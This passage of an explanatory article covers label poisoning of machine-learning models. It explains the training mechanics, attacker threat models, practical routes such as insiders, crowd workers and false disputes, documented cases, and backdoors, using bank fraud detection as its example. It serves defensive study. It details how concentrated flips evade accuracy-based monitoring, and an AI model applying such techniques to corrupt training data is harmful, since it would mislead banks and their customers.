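# Label poisoning attacks on deep learning models and their system-level risks

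## What training labels are and what it means to poison them

Label poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model in which the attacker changes some of the training labels, the answers from which the model learns, but leaves the examples unchanged. For instance, a fraudulent card payment keeps the same amount, merchant and time in a bank's records, but its label changes from "fraud" to "legitimate". A model trained on such records may then misjudge payments the attacker never touched. Label poisoning is a form of data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, and belongs to adversarial machine learning, the field that studies attacks on learning systems and defences against them. The harm can extend beyond the model because banks and other institutions use model outputs to decide which payments to block, which loans to grant and which cases to investigate.

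### How a network learns from labels

Suppose a bank wants a neural network to mark card payments as fraud or legitimate. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a deep network computes in many successive layers. The bank collects past payments and describes each one by an input, x, a list of numbers for details such as the amount, the type of merchant, the hour and the distance from the last purchase. It stores each input with a label, y, which is 1 for fraud and 0 for legitimate. The label often arrives later than the input and from somebody else, such as a cardholder who disputes a charge or an investigator who closes a case. Learning from such input-label pairs is called supervised learning.

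For every input the network computes a number p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability of fraud. A loss function then measures how far p lies from the label. A common choice, cross-entropy, sets the loss at −ln p when the label is "fraud" and at −ln(1 − p) when it is "legitimate". If the network gives a payment p = 0.9, the loss is about 0.11 under the label "fraud" and about 2.30 under the label "legitimate". Training is a search for parameters θ that make the average loss over all n payments small:

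L(θ) = (1/n) Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's output for payment i. Gradient descent carries out the search in repeated steps. Each step calculates how a small change in every parameter would alter the loss, then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. The formula doesn't check whether yᵢ is true, so a wrong label has the same weight in the sum as a right one. Gradient descent reduces the loss on a mislabelled payment by moving p towards the wrong answer.

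After training, the bank sets a threshold, say p = 0.5, above which it treats a payment as fraud. The inputs that fall exactly on the threshold form the decision boundary, which separates payments classified as fraud from those classified as legitimate. Wrong labels cause harm by shifting this boundary.

The bank also needs to know how the network handles payments it has not seen, so it keeps some labelled payments out of training as a test set. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one and trained standard networks on the result. One network reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs but 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing among ten classes would give. With the true labels, the same network also scored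 100% in training, and 85.75% on the test set. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore no evidence that the labels are right. The test set provides that evidence only if its own labels are correct, so researchers usually report clean accuracy, the share of untampered test inputs that a model classifies correctly.

### What counts as label poisoning

Formally, the attacker replaces the labels y₁, …, yₙ with a new list z₁, …, zₙ and keeps every input. A limit on the number of places where the two lists differ,

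Σ 1[zᵢ ≠ yᵢ] ≤ L,

is the poisoning budget. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, a paper whose work dates from 2014, state the problem in this form. Each replacement is a label flip. With two classes there is only one wrong answer to switch to. With more, the attacker has a choice, and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, define the basic version as a random pick among the wrong classes.

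*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, also uses "label flipping" for attacks in which the attacker creates new training examples and gives them wrong labels. The stricter sense, in which the inputs stay unchanged, is useful because it isolates what the labels alone can do.

Wrong labels also arise without an attacker, as when annotators slip, instructions are unclear, or a cardholder forgets a purchase and disputes it. These errors are called label noise. Poisoning differs from noise in that it is intentional, but a single wrong label does not reveal whether the person who entered it was careless or bribed. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) instead distinguishes the two by pattern, saying that noise falls at random while a poisoner picks the flips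 that hurt the model most. This describes a capable attacker, but a clumsy one may flip labels at random, and accidental errors can be systematic, as when investigators keep missing the same type of fraud. Ordinary noise also makes poisoning harder to notice. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) argues that labels are easier to manipulate than inputs because label errors are common, especially when the labels come from outside sources.

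Other poisoning attacks, called clean-label attacks, alter the inputs and leave the labels correct. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared platform but anti-virus software assigns the label. In a similar attack, an early and much-cited one described in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues composed emails containing an entire English dictionary. The filter's owner trained on these emails, correctly labeled as spam, and the filter came to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. With 101 such emails in a training set of about 10,000, it misfiled so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from keeping the filter. Many later attacks change both inputs and labels.

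Evasion attacks manipulate the inputs to a trained model, not its training data. For example, a fraudster might split one large purchase into several small ones so that a bank's fraud model classifies each as legitimate. This does not change the model's parameters, so the fraudster has to repeat it for every fraudulent purchase. A poisoner changes the model's decision boundary, and the model applies the new boundary to all customers' payments until the bank retrains it on corrected labels.

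### What the attacker wants

Attackers who poison labels may want general damage, chosen errors or a backdoor.

General damage means making a model wrong too often to be useful. For example, someone with access to a bank's case files might flip labels throughout them until the fraud model trained on them blocks so many honest customers that the bank switches it off. Security researchers call this an availability attack or an untargeted attack.

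Some attackers want a model to fail on particular inputs and prefer that it work normally on all others. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* gives the example of a loan applicant who corrupts a lender's training labels so that the resulting model approves the applicant's loan.

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker adds. A fraud model with a backdoor might approve every payment whose amount ends in 37 cents. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that the attacker must act twice, first to plant the rule during training and later to present the trigger to the working model. Most published backdoor attacks add the trigger to some training inputs and change their labels, but researchers have also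 built backdoors by changing labels alone.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, simple label flipping may need a large percentage of corrupted examples to do general damage, whereas a handful of wrongly labelled examples can be enough to induce a chosen error. These aims also differ in how likely the victim is to notice the attack, which depends on what the victim measures.

### Measuring a model, and what accuracy hides

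Suppose the bank tests three versions of its network on the same 1,000 payments, of which 20 are fraudulent and 980 legitimate.

| | Working model | Model after general damage | Model that marks everything legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud caught | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Fraud missed | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Legitimate payments blocked | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| Legitimate payments passed | 970 | 920 | 980 |
| Accuracy | 98.5% | 93.0% | 98.0% |
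| Recall | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Precision | 60% | 14% | undefined |
| False-positive rate | 1.0% | 6.1% | 0% |

Accuracy is the share of all payments that the model classifies correctly, which for the working model is (15 + 970) / 1,000. Recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the model catches, 15 of 20. Precision is the share of the model's alarms that are fraud, 15 of 25. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate payments that the model blocks, 10 of 980. A bank can change the balance between these measures by moving the threshold. A lower threshold usually catches more fraud but also blocks more legitimate payments.

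The model in the last column marks every payment legitimate, so it catches no fraud, yet its accuracy is 98%, half a percentage point below that of the working model. Its precision is undefined because it raises no alarms. General damage, by contrast, is visible in every row, which fits what Vassilev and colleagues concluded, that routine monitoring usually exposes availability attacks.

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) derives a bound from this arithmetic. If an attack ruins a model's performance on one class and leaves the other classes alone, accuracy can fall by no more than that class's share of the data. For the bank, the limit is two percentage points, whatever the network's design. Dahme tested a small network that recognises vehicles by their sound, using about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, 84.4% of them cars and 2.7% trucks. After Dahme changed 48 truck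 labels (0.5% of the dataset) to "car", the network classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, averaged over three training runs, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

The training data held only about 182 trucks, so 48 flips corrupted roughly a quarter of the class. The unchanged accuracy is a little odd, because if the clean network had recognised nearly all the trucks, failing to recognise them after the attack should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. The clean network may already have mistaken many trucks for something other than cars, or the network may have improved on other vehicles after the attack, but Dahme gives no class-by-class figures. The bound does not depend on the experiment.

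Like accuracy, the size of a poisoning budget can be misleading, because a small percentage of all labels may be a large part of the class that matters. If the bank's training data had the same proportion of fraud as its test payments, an attacker who flipped five fraud labels in every thousand payments would corrupt 0.5% of all labels but 25% of the fraud labels.

Recall would reveal a collapse in detection across the whole fraud class, but it helps much less against a narrower target. If only one of the 15 frauds that the working model catches went through the attacker's favoured merchant, missing it would lower recall from 75% to just 70%. With a backdoor, even a full set of measures may look normal, because an ordinary test set contains few triggers or none. Researchers who study backdoors therefore report the trigger success rate, the share of inputs carrying the trigger that receive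 the attacker's chosen answer. The bank generally can't compute this rate because, unlike the researchers, it doesn't know the trigger.

### A short history

Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and the dictionary attack on the spam filter followed in 2008. Label poisoning became a research subject in its own right with *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011), which studied a then-popular type of classifier that separates two classes by a boundary with the widest possible margin. Xiao and colleagues extended that work with stronger attacks and described a practical route for them, in which users deliberately mislabel mail to mislead a spam filter that learns from their feedback. Researchers turned to deep networks around 2017. That year BadNets,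 the first published backdoor poisoning attack, showed that adding a small patch to some training images and changing their labels could plant a hidden rule in an image classifier. Larger networks needed more data than any one organisation could check by hand, and Goldblum and colleagues described in 2020 how developers had come to gather it from anonymous sources on the web and from the users of chatbots and spam filters. With large language models, labels have come to include judgements about which of two answers is better, made by other models as well as by people. Developers train the models partly on these judgements, and Zhao and colleagues list this stage among those open to poisoning.

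## Who can change the labels, and what they need to know

Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For label poisoning, the relevant knowledge is about the model and its data, and what the attacker can do depends on which labels they can write to and how many of those they can change.

Papers differ widely on who can change the labels and what they need to know. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* studies an attacker who wants to cause a single wrong decision. *GShield* (2025) covers federated learning, in which participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server without sharing their data. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, ask how much general damage one dishonest participant can do in this setting.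 *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) tests ways to audit a dataset after someone has planted a backdoor by changing only the labels.

| Paper | Attacker wants | Attacker knows | Labels within reach | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* | One chosen input misclassified | The type of model, but not its parameters, loss function or training procedure | The whole training set | Any subset |
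| *GShield* | One class mistaken for another | Its own data | Its own examples | Every label of the class under attack |
| El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi | General damage | The model's parameters in every round of training | A share of each round's examples | A fixed fraction of that share |
| *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* | A backdoor | All the training images and the trigger | The whole training set | 1,500 of 50,000 (3%) |

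### How each answer changes the attack

The attacker's aim affects both the number of flips and what the attacker needs to know. An attacker who wants to do general damage doesn't need to know about any particular customer, but one who wants a single loan approved must know in advance how that application will appear in the model's input.

A backdoor attacker must also be able to present the trigger to the finished model, which fewer outsiders can do. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry. Only 6.6% said that outsiders could reach their training data, and 4.7% said that outsiders could both reach the data and submit inputs to the finished model. The extra condition is easy to meet for a payment model, because anyone with a card can submit an input.

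A white-box attacker, who knows the model and its training data, can calculate which label flips will do the most harm, while a black-box attacker, who knows neither, has to guess. Many attackers would fall somewhere between. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker who knows the network's design but not its current parameters could train a stand-in model, called a surrogate, on whatever examples they can see, then try out flips on it and submit the ones that hurt it most. The researchers expect this to work less well than full knowledge, but they did not measure the difference. The cruder attack in *GShield* needs no surrogate, because the attacker relabels every example it holds of one class instead of choosing among them.

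An attacker also benefits from knowing how the defender checks the data. One part of *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* gives the attacker the defender's scoring code and treats the resulting damage only as a lower bound on what such an attacker could achieve.

The number of labels an attacker can reach is different from the number they change. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi write k for the share of training examples whose labels the attacker can write to, and b for the fraction of those labels that the attacker may flip. The share of all labels that end up wrong is then at most

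ρ = k × b.

In a training set of 10,000 payments, a contractor who labels 1,000 and falsifies half of them (k = 10%, b = 50%) flips 500 labels. A database administrator who can edit 5,000 labels and falsifies a tenth of them (k = 50%, b = 10%) also flips 500. In both cases ρ is 5%, but the administrator can look for the 500 most damaging flips in a pool five times as large. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested such combinations on images of handwritten zeros and ones. For the same ρ, a larger k often reduced accuracy more than a larger b, and when k was small, raising b made little difference.

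That advantage comes from having more flips to choose from, so it depends on knowing which ones to choose. Someone who flips labels at random gains nothing from a larger pool of similar examples. The labels within the attacker's reach were a random sample in the experiments, but they seldom are in practice. A clerk who handles disputes for a single merchant might see 1% of a bank's labels but nearly all of those that concern that merchant. That access is close to ideal for hiding fraud at that merchant, though poorly suited to causing general damage.

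An attacker may falsify only a few labels because they have little access or because they are being careful. The attacker in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* supplies the labels for 50,000 images and falsifies 3% of them. A real labelling company in that position could falsify far more, and only the fear of being caught would stop it.

An attacker's power also depends on when they can choose which labels to flip. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi trained their models for 200 passes through the data. In every pass, the attacker received a new random set of examples, looked at the current state of the model and chose new flips. Someone who corrupts a stored file of labels has to choose once, before training starts, and can't correct the choice if the model responds unexpectedly.

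### Ways to reach the labels

In an appendix, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi list several practical routes for label poisoning, including crowd workers, insiders at data suppliers, compromised labelling tools and collaborative training. Banks and online services create further routes when they use customers' reports as labels.

Companies pay crowd workers, usually through an online platform, to label images or text or to judge which of two chatbot answers is better. Workers see each example and enter its label directly. But they can label only the items they take on, other workers may label the same items, and they normally know nothing about the model. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, points out that malicious workers can choose which items to label and mix false answers with correct ones, which makes them hard to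 detect.

The same memorandum cites research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which 25% to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. Hershkovitz concludes that a coordinated 3% to 5% of annotators could significantly alter a model's behaviour. This conclusion seems hasty, because the suspicious responses were not necessarily malicious, and workers who supply 3% of the labels are in a much weaker position than an attacker who can search the whole dataset for the most damaging 3%.

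An insider at a data supplier may be able to edit the labels of thousands of records without access to the systems that produce the inputs. Insiders also know what ordinary records and errors look like, which helps them make false labels plausible. They often can't reach the model, which the customer trains elsewhere, or the labels the customer buys from other suppliers. At a bank, a fraud investigator can falsify the outcomes of their own cases, and a database administrator may be able to falsify the outcomes of all cases, though the bank's access logs may show who made the change.

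An outsider who breaks into the labelling software can do much of what an insider can. By altering the annotators' screen or a script that processes their answers, the intruder can change the stored labels without touching the raw data. A corrupted script affects every answer it processes from then on, but not labels already stored elsewhere. MITRE, a US non-profit, describes a comparable opening in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. An outside researcher found that a misconfigured server at the facial-recognition company Clearview AI let anyone register for its private code repository, which contained keys to cloud storage holding 70,000 video samples. MITRE warns that future versions of the software could have been corrupted, but does not report that anyone altered the data.

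User reports give many people limited influence over training labels. Anyone with an email account can mark a message as spam or legitimate, and the provider may use that report as a training label. Users can label only the messages in their own mailboxes, and the provider decides how much weight each report carries. An attacker can get around the first limit by controlling many accounts, sending mail to them and marking it as legitimate. This goes beyond label poisoning in the strict sense, because the attacker supplies new examples as well as false labels.

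Customer disputes work in a similar way but cost more. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank may reverse it (a chargeback) and later use the payment as an example of fraud. A dishonest customer can therefore get a genuine purchase labeled "fraud" by falsely disputing it. The opposite error requires an account holder who sees fraudulent payments and doesn't report them, so that they stay labeled "legitimate". Neither can change the labels on other customers' payments. Each false dispute also requires a real purchase and may lead to an investigation, so changing thousands of labels would take a large, well-funded group.

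Automatic labelling rules replace human annotators when there is too much data for people to read. A bank might, for example, label as fraud every payment from a device on a blocklist. Anyone who can edit the rule or the blocklist can change many labels at once. But the change affects only the examples that match the rule, so the attacker can't pick individual records and may leave an obvious pattern. An outsider who works out the rule can exploit it without editing anything, by making the wrong payments match. Some developers use a trained "teacher" model to produce the labels, so an attacker who controls that model can control the labels.

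In federated learning, a participant fully controls its own records but no one else's. The attacker in *GShield* relabels all its records of one class as another, trains on them for a fixed number of passes and sends the update to the server as an honest participant would. The server is honest, and the attacker doesn't control it. However, as Hershkovitz notes, the server can't see participants' private data, so nobody outside the dishonest organisation can inspect the labels.

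### Documented cases

The clearest public case of label poisoning is Gmail's. In *Attacks against machine learning*, which describes Google's work against abuse, Bursztein (2018) wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the Gmail filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". There were at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The reports changed the labels but not the emails, although the spammers had presumably sent much of the mail themselves. Bursztein calls these events attempts and gives no figure for any extra spam that reached users, so the article shows that the attacks took place but not that they caused harm. It recommends several countermeasures, including a limit on how many training examples each user can contribute. It also describes black markets where attackers buy user accounts in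 bulk, so such a limit makes the attack more expensive but does not rule it out.

MITRE's catalogue also contains a 2020 incident called "VirusTotal Poisoning". VirusTotal is a Google service that checks submitted files with many anti-virus programs and shares the results. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. An unknown person had taken a real sample, generated many mutated versions with a code-altering tool and uploaded them within a short time. All of them had the same compile time, which helped expose the scheme. Most of the mutated versions would not run, but several anti-virus companies began to classify them as that ransomware.

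The uploader altered the files, but others labelled them, so this was not strictly label poisoning. MITRE reports that the altered files contaminated the data used to train models to detect this ransomware, but mentions no loss to any user.

In an older experiment with VirusTotal, the Russian anti-virus company Kaspersky Lab used false labels to try to show that its rivals were copying its verdicts without checking them. According to Silicon UK's *Kaspersky Denies ‘False Positive’ Campaign Against Rivals*, a Kaspersky analyst told journalists in January 2010 that the company had created ten harmless files and submitted them as dangerous. Within a week and a half, other anti-virus products were flagging all ten. Softpedia's *Kaspersky Lab Accused of Creating Fake Malware to Discredit Competitors* reports that 14 other engines had adopted the verdict.

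The details vary between accounts. Kaspersky mentioned 20 files in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, while Krebs on Security (2015) attributes the files to a German computer magazine. In every account the files were harmless, so the false verdict misled the rivals. But they may have copied it into their lists of known threats without training any model on it. Kaspersky said that the files were useless to everyone and could not have caused false alarms.

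In August 2015 Reuters reported a more serious allegation, in a story carried by Lincoln Daily News. Anonymous former employees said that Kaspersky had run a secret campaign to make competitors' products flag harmless files as malicious. Kaspersky denied it.

More recent cases resemble label poisoning but do not meet its definition. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. They were cutting corners rather than committing sabotage, but they had direct access to training data and did not follow the rules for producing it. In April 2026, Hershkovitz described four prominent cases of data poisoning. Three involve content that models absorb from users or the web, including material from a Russian-linked propaganda network active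 until 2025, and the fourth is a research study on drug dosing.

No financial firm appears among those four cases. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, warns in its framework for AI risks that attackers could mark fraudulent transactions as legitimate, or systematically feed misleading information to credit and trading models that keep learning from new data, but it reports no incident. The lack of a public case in these sources is only weak reassurance, because a bank could miss such an attack and would have little reason to announce one it discovered.

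### Are the assumed attackers realistic?

Many papers assume an attacker who can see all the training data and change any label, and critics object that hardly anyone has that much access. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi similarly object that earlier attacks that degrade a model's overall performance by changing only labels typically require control of at least 85% of the labels or access to the victim's validation data, the examples a developer sets aside for checking the model during development.

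The best evidence for the objection is the survey by Grosse and colleagues, in which 71.6% of respondents said that outsiders could not reach their training data. The researchers also compared the share of training data that attackers alter in published experiments with the share that companies take from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacks altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three they altered more. About 30% of respondents used no public data, and about 20% took some, but less than a tenth, of their data from public sources. At most 11% took between 10% and 30%, the range that most of the papers studied. The public share also overstates how much an attacker could alter, since nobody can rewrite the whole of a public source.

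The survey's questions covered training data in general, so the answers may miss people who can influence only the labels. A bank may lock its database and still let every cardholder influence the labels through disputes, and an employee of that bank could truthfully answer that outsiders have no access. The headline figure also excludes insiders and customers, because Grosse and colleagues counted employees and clients separately from third parties. Even among respondents whose data was inaccessible, 17% had taken more than half of it from public sources. Only 4.8% of the sample, about 13 people, worked in finance and insurance, which is too few to conclude much about banks in particular.

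Whether a given budget is realistic depends on how many participants train the model. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi report serious damage from flipping 5% of the labels, and tested budgets of up to 45%. Some companies run federated learning across thousands or even billions of devices. In a network of a million equal participants, an attacker would need complete control of 50,000 to corrupt 5% of the labels. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also cite earlier evidence that so few participants are compromised in practice that even basic versions of federated learning can hold up surprisingly well. But if 20 banks of equal size train a fraud model together, a single dishonest bank holds 5% of the labels.

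Studying very powerful attackers is useful because a defense that can withstand someone with full knowledge and free choice of labels can also withstand most weaker attackers, and it doesn't depend on keeping the model secret. Grosse and colleagues found that the conditions for every type of attack they examined occur in practice. They call for more work on attacks with small budgets, and note that a few papers already assume budgets below 3%.

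An attack that changes only a few labels can still be unrealistic because of what the attacker needs to know. To find the most damaging 3% of labels, an attacker may have to examine all of them, together with the inputs and a good imitation of the model. When El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi had the attacker flip the same number of labels at random, the model generally lost less accuracy. The results for random flips are probably the better guide to what a crowd worker or disgruntled clerk could do if they wanted to cause general damage but saw only one batch of records and nothing of the model.

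## How wrong labels change what a network learns

Random label flips do less harm than chosen ones because they rarely push the network toward the same wrong answer. A deep network can train on data in which most labels are wrong and still classify new inputs well if the errors are scattered. But a few thousand errors on one kind of payment can reverse how the network classifies those payments. Both results follow from how a single label affects the network's output during training.

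### The pull of one label

A network that chooses between two answers first computes a score s, which can be any number, and turns it into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Gradient descent needs the slope of the loss with respect to s, meaning how fast the loss changes as s rises. The slope is the product of two rates. As s rises, p rises at the rate p(1 − p). Under the label "fraud" (y = 1) the loss is −ln p, which changes with p at the rate −1/p, so the slope is

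−(1/p) × p(1 − p) = p − 1.

When the label is "legitimate" (y = 0), the loss is −ln(1 − p), which changes with p at the rate 1/(1 − p), so the slope is p. For either label, the slope is p − y.

With more classes, the network computes one score for each. The slope for each class is again its probability minus its label, which is 1 for the class named in the data and 0 for all others. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) shows that wrong labels influence a deep network's gradient only through this difference. The rest of the gradient describes how each parameter affects the scores and does not depend on the label.

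The size of p − y therefore measures how hard a label pulls on the score. Suppose the network already assigns a fraudulent payment p = 0.99. The correct label pulls the score up with a strength of 0.01, while a flipped label pulls it down with a strength of 0.99, 99 times as hard.

| Probability given to the true class | Pull of a correct label | Pull of a flipped label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
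| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 999 |

If 100 fraudulent payments are so alike that the network can't tell them apart, flipping one label lowers the network's confidence p by one percentage point and changes no decision. At p = 0.99, the 99 correct labels push p up with a total strength of 99 × 0.01 = 0.99, and the flipped label pushes it down with a strength of 0.99. These balance, so training settles there. More generally, if a share q of the labels is wrong, p settles at 1 − q.

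### Common patterns first, wrong labels later

Real payments are seldom identical, so a network can often do better than this balance. Early in training its outputs are near 0.5, so all labels pull about equally hard and the majority determines the direction. If 60% of the labels on a type of fraud are right and 40% are wrong, the wrong ones cancel two thirds of the pull of the right ones. The remaining third still moves the network towards the right answer.

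As the network improves, the pull of the correct labels falls almost to zero, while the pull of the wrong ones approaches its maximum of 1. Gradient descent can then lower the loss further only by fitting the wrong labels. This requires using details that distinguish the mislabelled payments from similar ones, such as an exact amount at an exact minute. Large networks have enough parameters to store such details for each example, which researchers call memorisation.

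Liu and colleagues proved that this sequence occurs even in a simple linear classifier that separates two clusters of points, if each point has enough dimensions. They also observed it in a 34-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. At first the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled photographs, but it gradually switched to the wrong labels.

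Language models can also learn to give right answers before they learn the false ones in their training data. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes models trained on additions, some with false answers such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000, the models gave the right answer (here 5485) to nearly all the mislabeled sums, although the training data never contained those right answers. By the end of training, they reproduced the false answers. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) reports the same two stages in a much smaller test, with 100 artificial examples and a 10% chance of flipping each label.

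Zhang and colleagues, whose network fitted random labels on CIFAR-10, also gave random labels to the 1.28 million training photographs of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. A standard network reproduced 95.2% of those labels but classified only 0.11% of new photographs correctly, about what guessing would give. The researchers also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples described by d numbers each. For a million payments described by 50 numbers each, about two million parameters are enough.

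Memorising wrong labels damages a model's other answers more in some cases than in others. When Zhang and colleagues randomised a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every training label, but their error rate on new photographs rose steadily towards the 90% expected from guessing. The models in *Reason to Rote*, by contrast, remained almost perfect on sums outside the training data after memorising the wrong answers in it. Addition follows an exact rule, which may make exceptions easier to keep separate. A network's ability to store exceptions also helps an attacker who wants to cause only specific errors. Zhao and colleagues point out that a deep network can memorise poisoned examples without performing much worse on the rest.

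Networks do not always learn correct labels first. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks trained on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) learned the wrong labels faster than the correct ones. The gap was wider when fewer labels were wrong. These networks processed the whole training set at every step, and the paper suggests that such training can give each wrong label a stronger signal than each correct one. Modular arithmetic also lacks an easy common pattern, since neighbouring numbers have different answers, so the correct labels may have had no early advantage.

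Defences that stop training early or discount what a network learns late depend on the network learning common patterns before it memorises wrong labels. They may fail if an attacker flips the labels on thousands of similar payments, because those wrong labels also form a common pattern.

### The local majority rule

Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, compared image networks with k-nearest neighbours, an older method that finds the training examples most similar to an input and chooses their most common label. The networks tended to give the same answer as this method. Their output probabilities also roughly matched the shares of the labels among similar examples, as the balance p = 1 − q would suggest. The researchers stopped training before the networks could memorise much, so these results best fit networks trained that way.

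The rule explains how a network can survive an enormous number of random errors. Suppose there are K classes, and each label has a probability ρ of changing to one of the other K − 1 classes, picked at random. Among similar examples of one class, the true label keeps a share of about 1 − ρ, and each wrong label gets about ρ/(K − 1). The true label stays the most common as long as

1 − ρ > ρ/(K − 1), or ρ < (K − 1)/K.

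Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, studied label errors spread evenly across the wrong classes. They proved that suitable networks approach the lowest possible error rate as the training data grow without end, provided the share of wrong labels stays below a limit. That limit is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. It rises with the number of classes because each wrong class receives a smaller share of the errors. If every flip of a given class goes to the same wrong class, the limit drops to 50%, however many classes there are.

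Drory and colleagues got broadly similar results in their experiments. When they flipped labels to one fixed class, accuracy held until about half the labels had changed. When they replaced labels at random, it held until they had replaced close to 90%. A random replacement could match the true class, so on ten-class data about 81% of the labels were actually wrong at that point.

Real datasets are finite, so a small group of similar examples can end up with mostly wrong labels by chance. With two classes and 30% of labels flipped at random, a group of five similar examples has a majority of correct labels only 84% of the time. For a group of 101, the figure is above 99.99%. Random errors are therefore most dangerous for rare kinds of input, even when the error rate is well below the limit.

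An attacker can do more damage by giving similar examples the same wrong label than by scattering the same number of errors. Drory and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits from MNIST with 20% of the labels wrong. When they scattered the errors, the network classified nearly 100% of test images correctly. When they grouped similar images and gave every image in a chosen group the same wrong label, accuracy fell to about 80%. The network predicted the false labels in the affected groups and the true ones elsewhere. As an everyday example of such errors, the paper describes an annotator who labels every poodle a cat.

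Suppose that 10,000 of a bank's 1,000,000 payments form a distinct group, such as gift card purchases from one merchant, and that all of them are fraudulent. An attacker who flips 5,001 of their labels to "legitimate" changes just over 0.5% of all labels, but most of the group is now labeled legitimate. A network that follows the local majority will then classify such payments as legitimate. If the attacker instead flipped 5,001 labels chosen at random from the whole dataset, only about 50 would fall in the group, and 99.5% of its labels would still be "fraud".

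The 0.5% estimate assumes that the network treats the group as separate from other payments and that all the group's labels were correct before the attack. The attacker may need more flips if the network also learns from similar fraud at other merchants, and will need fewer if some of the group's payments were legitimate to begin with. The attacker must also know which payments belong together, or have a copy of the model to calculate which flips would do the most damage.

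### Rare classes

Fraudulent payments are a small share of all payments. In a dataset of 1,000,000 payments with 2,000 frauds, an attacker who flips 1,000 fraud labels to "legitimate" changes 0.1% of all labels but half of the fraud labels.

Even if the attacker picks those 1,000 frauds at random, the recall of a network that follows local shares could fall almost to zero, while its accuracy would fall by at most 0.2 percentage points. Fraudulent payments usually resemble some legitimate ones. If 80% of the payments of a certain type are fraudulent, the network gives them p = 0.8 and the bank blocks them. After the attack, only 40% carry a fraud label, so the network gives them p = 0.4 and, at a threshold of 0.5, the bank lets them all through. The same happens to any type with a fraud share below 100%, because halving that share leaves it under 50%. The theorem that Priebe and colleagues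 build on requires fewer than half the labels in either class to be wrong, and this attack reaches that limit in the fraud class.

Yet the bank could undo much of this damage by lowering its threshold to 0.25, because random flips within the fraud class halve every probability but keep the payments in the same order. The attack might have little effect on a bank that always investigates the day's 500 most suspicious payments, although the model's estimates would be noisier because it learned from half as many fraud examples.

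Concentrated flips cannot be corrected by lowering the threshold. If the 2,000 frauds consist of 1,000 stolen cards and 1,000 hijacked accounts, an attacker can use the same number of flips to relabel all the hijacked accounts as legitimate. The network then learns to treat hijacked accounts as legitimate and ranks them as less likely to be fraud than ordinary payments that look suspicious. A threshold low enough to catch the hijacked accounts would also block many honest customers.

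The direction of the flips also matters. Changing 1,000 legitimate labels to "fraud" at random uses the same budget but affects about one legitimate payment in a thousand. A third of all fraud labels would then be false, but they would be scattered among correctly labelled payments and would seldom form a local majority.

### Experiments with random errors

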